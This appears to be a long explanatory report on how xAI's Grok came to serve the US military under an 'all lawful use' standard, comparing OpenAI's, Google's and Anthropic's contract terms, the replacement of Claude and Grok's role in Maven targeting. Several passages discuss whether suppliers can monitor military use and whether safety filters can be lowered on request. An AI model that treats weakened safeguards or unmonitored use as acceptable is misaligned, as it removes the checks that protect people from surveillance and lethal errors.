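The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the new standard could conflict with common commercial safeguards and usage policies. It suggested that companies might need a "bifurcated product strategy", with separate products for the military and other customers.

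### What is known of xAI's agreement

Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the text of the February agreement. The public evidence for its terms is short:

- The New York Times reported that xAI had signed, and a defence official confirmed to Axios that the agreement covers classified systems.
- Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard.
- In late February, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) described a deal for Grok to start operating on the military's classified cloud.
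- In May, Fortune (2026) wrote that xAI and OpenAI had both agreed to terms similar to Google's, which allow use for "any lawful purpose".
- On 1 May the Pentagon named SpaceX, xAI's owner, among eight companies whose AI it would deploy for "lawful operational use".

xAI's earlier contract is public only in part. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes heavily redacted papers from the July 2025 awards, including xAI's. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". By September 2026 the government had released paperwork on classified networks only for OpenAI, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' documents.

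The general standard is fairly well established by several news reports and an official announcement that uses similar words. It is not publicly known whether xAI must reduce Grok's refusals, whether the company can see how the military uses the model, or whether the agreement mentions surveillance or weapons. The contract's type, length and price are also unknown.

Altman predicted in March that at least one company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". He was describing a competitor, and nothing suggests he had seen its contract. xAI may have accepted the standard unconditionally or obtained undisclosed safeguards. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to every AI company, but nothing public shows whether xAI accepted them. In July, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how xAI's February wording differed from the agreements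 announced in May.

### How OpenAI's and Google's terms compare

OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon contract on 28 February, and they are the best available evidence of what terms a supplier could obtain under the "all lawful use" standard. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", then describes limits on weapons and surveillance. Most of those limits refer to existing law or Pentagon policy.

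The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules. The published wording contains no ban where the rules do not require human control. OpenAI's summary of its position is broader, with a plain rule against directing autonomous weapons.

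OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with the limits defined by existing authorities. After employees and users protested, OpenAI announced stronger language on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

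Tillipman identifies two weaknesses in the new language. Its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could tie the ban to the government's own reading of those laws. The word "intentionally" could also exempt from the ban information about Americans that turns up during a search with another purpose. The published text does not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon and OpenAI could disagree about whether a given search counts.

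OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules that existed at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but has no general clause applying the law as it stood at signing. Washington Technology concluded that whether the older rules would still apply depends on language OpenAI has not published. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law does not usually work the way OpenAI claims. The question became more important in June, when Trump ordered an update of the weapons directive.

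OpenAI's technical controls may protect its limits better than its contract's wording does. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and involves security-cleared staff. It says it can check independently whether the Pentagon crosses its limits. But if a filter blocks a legal request, the published terms do not settle whether the Pentagon can demand its removal. The arrangement is at odds with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, because it may give OpenAI more practical control over how the military uses its model than Anthropic had under a usage policy it could not enforce technically.

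A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon's late-February offer to Anthropic included some of the company's proposed language on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the offer still let the Pentagon set those limits aside when it considered this necessary.

A source confirmed to Axios that Google agreed to "all lawful use" in late April (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The deal amended Google's $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). The Information reported the deal's detailed terms, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full contract is classified.

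Google's contract reportedly states that the military should not use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If these reports are right, Google gave up the control that OpenAI considers its main safeguard. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

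The Pentagon used another phrase, "lawful operational use", in its announcement of 1 May. The word "operational" probably does not limit the permission to military operations, because the Pentagon listed intelligence and office work among the uses as well as warfighting. It also praised developers "that enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which suggests that it would accept few restrictions from suppliers. The announcement contained no contract language, and Warren asked whether all eight companies had the same terms.

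| | xAI, February | OpenAI | Google | Eight companies, 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Domestic surveillance | Unknown | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Reported statement against mass surveillance | Not disclosed |
| Autonomous weapons | Unknown | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Reported statement against use without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Not disclosed |
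| Safety filters | Unknown | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google reportedly adjusts them on request | Not disclosed |
| Evidence | Defence official and news reports | Extracts published by OpenAI | News reports citing unnamed sources | Pentagon announcement |

### The laws that remain as limits

With no restrictions from the supplier, the military's use of a model is limited only by the laws that govern the military. Those limits are real, but several have gaps where AI is most useful.

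The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. The Supreme Court strengthened this protection on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had asked Google which phones were near a credit union when it was robbed. The court held that this was a search because people have a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in records of their phone's location, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains that the request was a search even though police wanted only two hours of data and a company had the records.

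But the police in *Chatrie* demanded the records from Google, so the case did not involve an agency buying similar records from a willing seller. The ruling strengthens the argument against such purchases, since the buyer learns the same private facts, though government lawyers can still argue that a purchase is different.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) permits the government to surveil foreigners outside the United States for foreign intelligence without individual warrants. The government also collects large amounts of Americans' data this way, as Allison-Hope and Levine point out, because foreigners communicate with Americans. An "all lawful use" clause adds no protection for that data, so an analyst whom the rules allow to search it can use AI to do so under the contract.

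Executive Order 12333 sets rules for the intelligence agencies, including on information about Americans, but a president can change it without Congress. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Pentagon can also change many of its internal rules at any time. A use that violates policy one year may therefore comply the next without a new law. The Posse Comitatus Act is harder to change because it is a statute. It restricts the military's role in domestic law enforcement, but it has exceptions and does not cover every kind of analysis.

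The clearest gap in the standard is the purchase of data from brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, including phone locations. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Amodei objected to the standard partly because of such purchases, since AI makes the data far more revealing without changing its legal status.

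The law of armed conflict applies to every strike, whichever model helps plan it. Forces must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules govern the attack and the people responsible for it, but they do not require a person to approve every shot. Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

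The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary can waive its review process for urgent military need, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). An "all lawful use" clause gives the supplier no say over a waiver.

Allison-Hope and Levine also argue that the Pentagon has made violations of the law more likely by dismantling its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and similar teams. A contract that relies on the law gives less protection when the military has fewer people whose job is to apply it.

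### Three requests under three sets of terms

Three hypothetical requests help show how the standards differ. An analyst asks a model to examine purchased location data on Americans, a planner asks it to rank targets for a commander's approval, and an operator asks it to choose a target and release a weapon without human approval.

| Request | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms | "All lawful use" alone |
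|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse purchased location data on Americans | No, if it amounts to mass surveillance | No, if it is deliberate tracking; unclear if Americans appear incidentally | Yes, if the Pentagon considers it legal |
| Rank targets for a commander's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release a weapon with no human approval | No | No, where law or policy requires human control; otherwise the text has no ban | Yes, if the weapon and the attack are lawful |

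The sharpest disagreement is over the location data. If the analyst wants to map the movements of everyone who attended a protest, Anthropic's limit would forbid it. OpenAI's amended terms should too, since they name purchased data and deliberate tracking. The answer is less clear if the analyst is looking for a foreign spy and the model must examine thousands of Americans' movements to find one, because the Pentagon could argue that any surveillance of those Americans was incidental. Under "all lawful use" alone, whether either search is allowed depends on the Pentagon's view of the law, and the supplier has no separate grounds to object.

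All three sets of terms permit ranking targets, as long as the resulting strike is lawful. Anthropic objected to weapons that remove people from the decision entirely, but here a commander still decides. Anthropic's model, Claude, proposed targets in the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. OpenAI's ban on automated high-stakes decisions does not apply if the commander makes the decision. None of these terms sets a minimum time for the commander to study the list, so a hurried approval could satisfy all of them.

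The weapon request would break Anthropic's limit even if it were lawful. OpenAI's wording is narrower. Its contract's ban would not apply to an autonomous weapon the Pentagon had approved under its own policy, if that policy did not require human control at the moment of firing. OpenAI says its cloud-only service prevents this use anyway, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. Relying on the cloud is a substantial obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems.

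Under "all lawful use" alone, the Pentagon could release the weapon if it complied with the law of armed conflict and had passed the internal review or received a waiver. Grok might still refuse the task or be too unreliable for it, but xAI could not rely on the clause to stop the operation.

These answers describe what each contract allows, but a forbidden use could still happen. Anthropic could not see what military users typed, so it might never have learned of a breach. OpenAI says it can monitor use, which would make its narrower limits easier to enforce.

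### The case for and against the standard

The best argument for "all lawful use" is the Pentagon's, that in a democracy elected politicians rather than company executives should set the limits on the armed forces. Allison-Hope and Levine, who oppose the standard, accept that this seems sensible at first, because governments have legal duties to protect their citizens, while companies answer to shareholders.

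A single rule is also practical. Without one, the Pentagon would have to track eight suppliers' lists of forbidden uses. An officer who switched models during an operation might find that the new supplier forbids the task. If every supplier accepts the same standard, the military can choose a model for its quality and availability.

Tillipman replies that contracts are a poor way to make public policy, because officials and companies negotiate them privately and they bind only those who sign. Her objection applies to Anthropic's restrictions as well as to the Pentagon's standard. But it weakens the claim that the standard leaves decisions to elected lawmakers, since Congress did not vote for "any lawful use" and the Pentagon writes some of the rules that define it. If the reports about OpenAI's and Google's filters are correct, the Pentagon has also not achieved one rule for all suppliers.

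Amodei makes the opponents' strongest point, that the law has not caught up with AI. Lawmakers wrote many of the surveillance rules when agencies lacked the staff to examine everything they could legally obtain. AI removes much of that limit. Allison-Hope and Levine add that a company that accepts every lawful use in the United States will find it harder to refuse other governments, including those whose laws permit serious abuses.

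Supporters can answer that Congress should fix outdated laws and that courts can adapt old ones, as the Supreme Court did in *Chatrie*. A company's restriction is also an unreliable substitute for law, since the company can drop it or lose the contract to a rival. This is a good reason to prefer legislation in the long run, but it is less convincing before Congress acts, when the military can already use the models. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing safeguards on military AI.

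Secrecy makes the standard harder to defend. If a model analyses someone's location data on a classified system, that person will probably never know, and so cannot ask a court whether the analysis was legal. Reporters and most members of Congress cannot see the system either. The Pentagon interprets the law, acts on its interpretation and controls most of the evidence of what it did.

A serious weakness in the case for usage restrictions is that they do not solve this problem if the supplier cannot see how its model is used, as Anthropic could not. A written ban can still guide officers who intend to follow it, and monitoring of the kind OpenAI describes could reveal violations to someone outside the military. Whether xAI can monitor Grok's use on classified systems in this way is not public.

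## How Grok reached classified networks and Claude was replaced

xAI's signature allowed the Pentagon to use Grok on classified networks, but someone still had to put Grok there. The public uses Grok over the internet, on computers that xAI runs. Classified networks have no open connection to the internet, so the military needs its own copy of the model inside them.

### From a signed agreement to a working model

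The work starts with hardware. A large language model is a huge file of numbers, called weights, plus software that uses them to produce answers. Serving thousands of people at once takes racks of specialised chips. IL6 requires dedicated equipment, and Anthropic avoided building its own by going through Palantir and Amazon. The Pentagon has not said whose hardware runs Grok on its classified networks.

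A lawsuit over xAI's data centre near Memphis offers a partial clue to where the military's copy of Grok runs. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI, arguing that the company lacked an air permit for the gas turbines that power the centre. The Justice Department asked in June to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the suit threatened "the power supply for artificial-intelligence innovation" that supports military operations, according to Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*. If the military's copy runs on isolated hardware elsewhere, a power cut near Memphis would not switch it off, though it could delay the training of later versions. The word "innovation" is consistent with that possibility but does not show where the copy runs.

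The next step is security authorisation. DISA, the agency that sets the Impact Levels, reviews how a cloud service protects data and can approve it provisionally at a given level. The organisation that wants the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk on its own systems. A model that runs inside an approved platform can rely on some of the platform's protections, so reviewers have less to check. The Pentagon has announced an IL5 accreditation for Grok on GenAI.mil. The public evidence of approval for classified systems is a sentence in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), which described xAI as the second company after Anthropic with approval but did not give the level or the approving office.

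Both the company and the staff who install and repair the model need security clearances. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. xAI may have had a shortcut, because its new owner, SpaceX, launches military and intelligence satellites and already employs cleared staff. The Pentagon's later use of SpaceX's Starshield brand for Grok suggests that SpaceX's government business took on at least part of the work. Neither company has said who supports Grok on classified networks.

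A newly installed model has no access to the day's intelligence. Engineers have to connect it to software such as Maven, which finds the relevant reports, passes them to the model with instructions and displays the answer. The connection also has to respect each user's permissions, so that analysts can't use the model to learn about documents they aren't allowed to open. Connecting the model is the best-documented step for Grok. It was in Maven according to the June court filings, and in September Emil Michael described what Maven's users thought of it.

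The military also has to test whether the model gives accurate answers, follows instructions and resists manipulation. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (8 June 2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. The Pentagon has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how Grok scored or what score it needed.

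Updates require much of this work again. A company can replace a model on the internet overnight without its users doing anything, but on an isolated network staff have to bring the new version in through a controlled transfer, then scan, test and install it, possibly on several networks in turn. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for this. The Pentagon has not said whether it meets that target for Grok or which version its classified users have. Tests of the latest public version may therefore be a poor guide to the one that officers use.

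### When Grok became available at each level

Press accounts of Grok's arrival seem to contradict each other, partly because they treat approval, availability and use as the same thing.

On 23 February Axios described Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT as available in the military's unclassified systems, but staff could not open Grok on GenAI.mil until 31 August. Axios may have meant other systems. ChatGPT, which Axios also listed, joined GenAI.mil on the same day as Grok, which supports this reading. The July 2025 contracts paid for prototypes, so some offices may have been trying Grok in pilot projects. But Axios did not name the systems, and it may have counted the December agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil as availability.

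xAI's approval for classified systems in late February is compatible with Metz's report that the Pentagon was not yet using its technology there on 7 March, because approval comes before installation. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported this and added that work to install another model was under way. On that schedule, the move could not have begun before the second half of April. The Pentagon could still have installed Grok alongside Claude earlier.

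On 1 May, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) stated that the Pentagon had already deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX for "military scenarios", but it also described Claude as the only AI permitted in classified settings before the recent deals. Unless "recent" includes the February agreements, the earlier deployments must have been on unclassified systems.

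The Justice Department's June filing in the NAACP case is the strongest evidence that Grok was on classified networks, but news outlets reported its central claim differently. According to Gizmodo, the government called Grok one of four advanced models that could support national security uses and one of three that could support "mission-critical operations" on Secret and Top Secret networks. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* gave the same numbers. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* instead reported that four models supported operations on those networks, citing a statement by Stanley.

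The number of models on classified networks is more likely three. Gizmodo and E&E News both separate the two groups of models, and The Decoder could easily have merged them. Stanley's statement and the government's legal argument may also have used different wording. Grok is in the classified group under either count.

The government had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since it was trying to stop a lawsuit against xAI. "Can support" is also weaker than "supports every day". But the filing also described actual use of Grok in the campaign against Iran, and a false statement to a federal judge about a deployed system would carry serious risks. Grok was therefore probably running on some classified networks by June.

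| System | Evidence that Grok was available | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified systems other than GenAI.mil | Axios, 23 February 2026 | Which systems, and whether anyone used it regularly |
| GenAI.mil (IL5) | Department of War, 31 August 2026 | The reason for the delay |
| Secret networks (IL6) | Justice Department filing, June 2026 | The date of first use |
| Top Secret networks | The same filing | The date of first use and the number of users |

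The table leaves out IL7 because the only evidence for it is a plan the Pentagon announced in May. Press accounts of the June filing mention Top Secret networks but not IL7, and the two terms may not cover the same systems.

Grok therefore reached Secret networks at least two months before the less sensitive GenAI.mil. This is possible because a model does not have to pass through the lower levels first. In addition, Maven already ran a language model for a limited group of users, whereas GenAI.mil had to serve a workforce of more than three million.

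### Grok on GenAI.mil

Grok reached GenAI.mil months behind schedule, and the launch announcement did not explain the delay. Users can choose Auto, Fast or Expert mode, keep material together in projects, and save a sequence of steps as a "playbook" for colleagues to reuse. The Department of War's examples of suitable work were market research for equipment buyers and supply chain management for logistics staff. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion" and that the department offers free training on each of the portal's models.

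In December the Department of War said that Grok would give users "real‑time global insights" from X, Musk's social network, and a "decisive information advantage", but its launch announcement in August did not mention X. Live outside data is possible at IL5, since the department says the portal's version of Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. The department may have dropped the X feed, postponed it or left it out of the announcement.

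GenAI.mil had 1.7 million unique users when Grok joined, up from 1.3 million in its first five months. More than half the workforce had therefore tried the portal, but the figure doesn't distinguish daily users from people who logged in once.

Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September had mixed views of the portal. One had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This official blamed the way the Pentagon provides its models, because GenAI.mil has no API (which would let other programs call a model) and cannot work inside an email inbox.

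The same official complained of being unable to build agents, but the Washington Examiner reported in May that the Pentagon claimed staff had already deployed thousands of them. The official may have lacked access to the feature or meant agents that act in other software, which would need the missing API.

In December, officials listed Claude among the models that would soon follow Gemini onto the portal, but the dispute over Anthropic's terms ended that plan, as Vincent reported.

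### The removal of Claude

Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon worked to a 180-day timetable, which ended on 26 August if counted from his announcement on 27 February.

No single replacement was ready. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* pointed out that Grok might not be a direct substitute and that Palantir, which had built Claude into some of its defence work, might need other models. The military was also at war with Iran and using Claude in its operations there, so it could not switch Claude off and wait for a replacement.

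Judge Lin's March injunction did not stop the removal. By late April the Pentagon was cancelling contracts and still working to the 180-day timetable.

On 10 September, about two weeks after the period had ended, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned". He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. If "months" means at least two, Maven had stopped using Claude by early July, and probably after mid-April, since Stanley did not expect the transition to start before then.

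Michael did not say what the 90% measured, which could have been users, software systems, contracts or the volume of requests. The remaining 10% may have been the hardest to move, because teams tend to start with the simple cases.

The migration was nearly over when the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. On 5 October BBC News reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. If that is accurate, the removal took about seven months and missed its deadline by a few weeks at most. This is quick for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's own statement is the only evidence that the removal is complete.

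The Pentagon has not published how much of Claude's work each replacement model took over, so Grok's share is unknown. Michael mentioned both Grok and ChatGPT in Maven, and the Pentagon had also tested Google's models. The evidence suggests that several models, including Grok, replaced Claude.

### Why replacing a model is hard

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The source was describing the installation, and most of the work lies outside that step, so the remark is consistent with Stanley's estimate that the move could not even start for more than a month.

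Developers use trial and error with a particular model to write prompts, which are its standing instructions for a task. Suppose a team has instructed Claude to read field reports and return a list of vehicles, each with a time and a location. Another model might put the location first, leave out uncertain sightings or add a sentence of explanation. A program that expects a fixed format could then fail or put the data in the wrong place, and the team would have to rewrite the prompt and perhaps the program too.

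It then has to check the results again. Evidence that Claude summarised a certain type of report correctly does not show that Grok will, even if Grok scores higher on general tests. The new model also needs its own security approval. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

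Users also have to relearn which answers to double-check, since every model makes characteristic mistakes that people come to recognize over months of use. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition, because people would be looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most experienced users would have the most to relearn, since they had built the most elaborate ways of working around Claude.

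The way the Pentagon used Claude made it easier to replace. According to Kahn, the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude sat on top of existing software in a few controlled places and had no direct connection to weapons. The engineers therefore had to replace only a layer that reads and writes text, and could leave the systems underneath in place.

Even if the full D.C. Circuit ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon would have to install, approve and test Claude again to bring it back, and by then its staff would be used to other models.

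### How military users compared the models

The only public comparison of the models on classified systems comes from Michael. At the September briefing, he said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "have liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and had found Grok "way faster than both of them". He added that the models had different strengths depending on the mission.

Michael gave no figures, and the Pentagon has published no measurements of speed, accuracy or user satisfaction. It is not known how many people he was speaking for or what tasks they had tried. He was also not a neutral source, since he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its exclusion.

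Users may also have been comparing a recent OpenAI model with an old one from Anthropic. Michael referred to newer versions of ChatGPT but did not say which version of Claude the users had in mind, and the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude because it had been removing it since March. Such a comparison would still show which of the two models on the Pentagon's network was more useful, but not which company makes the better model.

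Michael's remark about Grok's speed is believable but narrow, because he did not claim that Grok was more accurate than Claude or ChatGPT. A model can be fast because it is small, has more chips for each user, has few users, or spends less time working through a problem before answering. Speed matters to an officer who asks many short questions during an operation. It matters less if the answers contain more mistakes, because checking them can take longer than the time saved.

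Earlier reports were more favourable to Claude. Some defence staff preferred Claude Gov, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Scientific American, and in February The New York Times described Grok as less advanced and less reliable than Claude. Those judgements are just as informal as Michael's, and the models have changed since. A useful test would be to give current versions of both models the same classified tasks on similar hardware and have analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

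### What several suppliers solve

Michael argues that the Pentagon should use several models because the leading AI company changes from month to month, and a military with only one model could be left with one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". With several on the network, the Pentagon can send each task to the model that suits it and keep working if a supplier withdraws, fails or falls out of favour. Having several also means that no supplier now has the leverage Anthropic had in February.

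The benefit depends on teams maintaining and testing each important task on at least two models, which costs more than using one. A team that writes all its prompts for Grok and tests only Grok will face the same delays it had with Claude, even with ChatGPT on the same network.

Agreement between two models also does not confirm that an answer is right, though disagreement is a useful warning. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so two models can make the same mistake, and both will repeat an error in an intelligence report they are both given.

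Adding models does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on the software that connects them. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok have all run inside Palantir's Maven, and the Pentagon could replace Anthropic in a few months partly because it kept that platform. Replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the maps, data connections and permissions that all the models use.

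## What Grok does in military systems, and the claim about Iran

Most of what the public knows about Grok's military work comes from one sworn declaration, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made on 15 June 2026. The US Department of Justice attached it to *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), its request that a federal court in Mississippi end the NAACP's lawsuit over the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Stanley is an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector. Lopez reported that Hegseth announced his appointment in a January speech at SpaceX's headquarters.

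### Stanley's declaration

The declaration concerns the Grok Gov Model, the Pentagon's name for the versions of Grok made for government use. Stanley wrote that the military "relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, as Common Dreams quotes him. A derivative is a public model that the company has adapted, for example by training it further or changing what it refuses to do. The government's lawyers did not explain how the Grok Gov Model differs from the public version.

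Stanley counted Grok as "one of only four" advanced models able to support national security work and "one of just three" suited to critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. The lawyers quote both numbers from the same paragraph of his declaration, which resolves the disagreement among news outlets in favour of three.

He also wrote that the Grok Gov Model has features "found in no other frontier AI model", meaning none of the other most advanced models. The lawyers gave the strikes on Iran as their example, but it is a weak one because Claude had been helping Maven's users draw up target lists since late 2024, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Grok may do the same work faster, as Michael later reported, but the lawyers didn't compare it with other models.

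Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He warned that losing the ability to deploy, refine and upgrade the model would severely affect many tools that the Pentagon's military and civilian staff use. He also wrote that xAI's data centres could provide a "critical surge" in an armed conflict, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The newspaper took this to mean a surge of electricity. Stanley more likely meant computing power, since the lawyers' memo mentions "limited reserve compute capability" in a similar warning.

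Michael's warnings about losing Grok are hard to reconcile with his count of the models that can do critical work on the same networks. If there are two others, losing Grok would cause delays and cost the Pentagon money, but would not leave it without a language model. He has argued for having several suppliers for this reason.

### From target lists to medical supplies

Stanley named roles for Grok that range from targeting to recruitment. The table gives an example of what a language model can do in each role. These examples are not reported uses of Grok.

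| Role | Example of the work |
|---|---|
| Targeting | List the missile launchers that appear in reports from one district since midnight, with the reports behind each entry. |
| Intelligence | Read 200 intercepted messages and pick out those that seem to concern the same commander. |
| Readiness | Work out from training and repair records which units could deploy within ten days, and what is holding the others back. |
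| Recruitment | Draft a reply to an applicant who asks whether an old knee injury rules out service. |
| Planning | Set out several ways to move a battalion to a port, with the assumptions behind each. |
| Report writing | Turn a watch officer's notes into a daily report in the required format. |
| Logistics forecasts | Explain when a base will run out of a spare part if its aircraft keep flying at the current rate. |
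| Red-teaming of adversary positions | Argue as an enemy commander would, so that planners can find the weak points in their own plan. |
| Personnel | Find the regulation that governs a sergeant's request for a transfer and summarise it. |
| Medical supply | Compare blood stocks at field hospitals with expected casualties and flag the first likely shortage. |

Most of these jobs involve reading documents and drafting text. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Most military requests to Grok may therefore be more like the sergeant's transfer than the task involving missile launchers.

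It is unclear, though, how Grok could have been filling the office roles in June, when Stanley made his declaration. Recruitment and personnel work is mostly unclassified, and staff still could not open Grok on GenAI.mil, the portal for such work. He may have meant other unclassified systems, small pilot projects or uses that the Pentagon was still planning. When Grok joined the portal, the Pentagon recommended it in similarly vague terms, for "numerous operational contexts", according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

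Mistakes matter far more in some of these roles than in others. A recruiter can correct a wrong answer with a phone call. A wrong entry on a target list can kill people, and a bad supply forecast may go unnoticed until the base runs out of supplies. Developers can have ordinary software do the arithmetic for forecasts, since it gives the same answer every time, and use the language model to find the records and explain the result.

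Red-teaming has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how accurately the model simulates the enemy. A model trained mostly on English-language text may simulate an Iranian commander who behaves as American analysts already expect. Planners would then become more confident in a plan that hasn't been properly challenged.

### How a language model works inside Maven

Project Maven used AI long before it used language models. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that when the project began in 2017, intelligence analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The project's engineers used computer vision to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Such software typically takes in an image and returns a box around an object, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. It does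 not read reports, so it cannot identify who is in the truck or explain why the truck matters.

A language model can read the reports. The Pentagon has not explained in detail how Grok works in Maven, but descriptions of the platform and of Claude's earlier role suggest a sequence like this:

1. Data arrives from radar, satellites, drones, intercepted communications and other sources, and Maven combines it into one picture of the battlefield.
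2. Computer vision and other programs turn the raw feeds into records, each with an object, a place and a time.
3. An analyst types a request, such as a list of the missile batteries that moved overnight. Maven finds the relevant records and passes them to the language model with instructions.
4. The model returns a summary or a list in a format that Maven can display.
5. The analyst checks the answer against the reports and images, corrects it and sends it on.

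According to Klare, once Maven had Claude, its users could request targets by type, such as radar stations, communications nodes or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list, all within minutes. Grok probably took over some of this work when Maven moved off Claude, since Michael says Maven's users had tried Grok by September.

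The operator sees all of this on one screen. In March Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with "a single visualization tool", Klare reports. In September Stanley gave a looser count, "six, eight, ten", according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

A language model's answer can appear on that screen as a paragraph or a list. An answer based on one doubtful intercept reads as smoothly as one supported by ten reports, so the analyst needs a quick way to open the sources behind each entry. The Pentagon has not said whether Grok's answers in Maven link to their sources.

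Maven also proposes courses of action, including which unit is best placed to strike, from which direction and with what munitions. Klare does not say how much of this the language model does and how much is done by ordinary software, which can compare distances, fuel and weapons on its own. An official who credits "Maven" with a result is therefore crediting databases, maps, computer vision and a language model together.

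### Access to military and intelligence databases

In his speech of 12 January 2026, Hegseth promised to "make all appropriate data" from the military's IT systems available for "AI exploitation". Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reports that he said data from intelligence databases would also go into AI systems. He cited "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations and said that AI is "only as good as the data that it receives".

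Without such data, Grok might explain how an Iranian missile launcher works, but it could not give a launcher's current location. The Pentagon can supply such facts by training the model on secret data, but this builds the information into the weights, where it is hard to remove or to hide from some users. It can also use software to look up the relevant records for each question, as Maven does, which leaves the weights unchanged.

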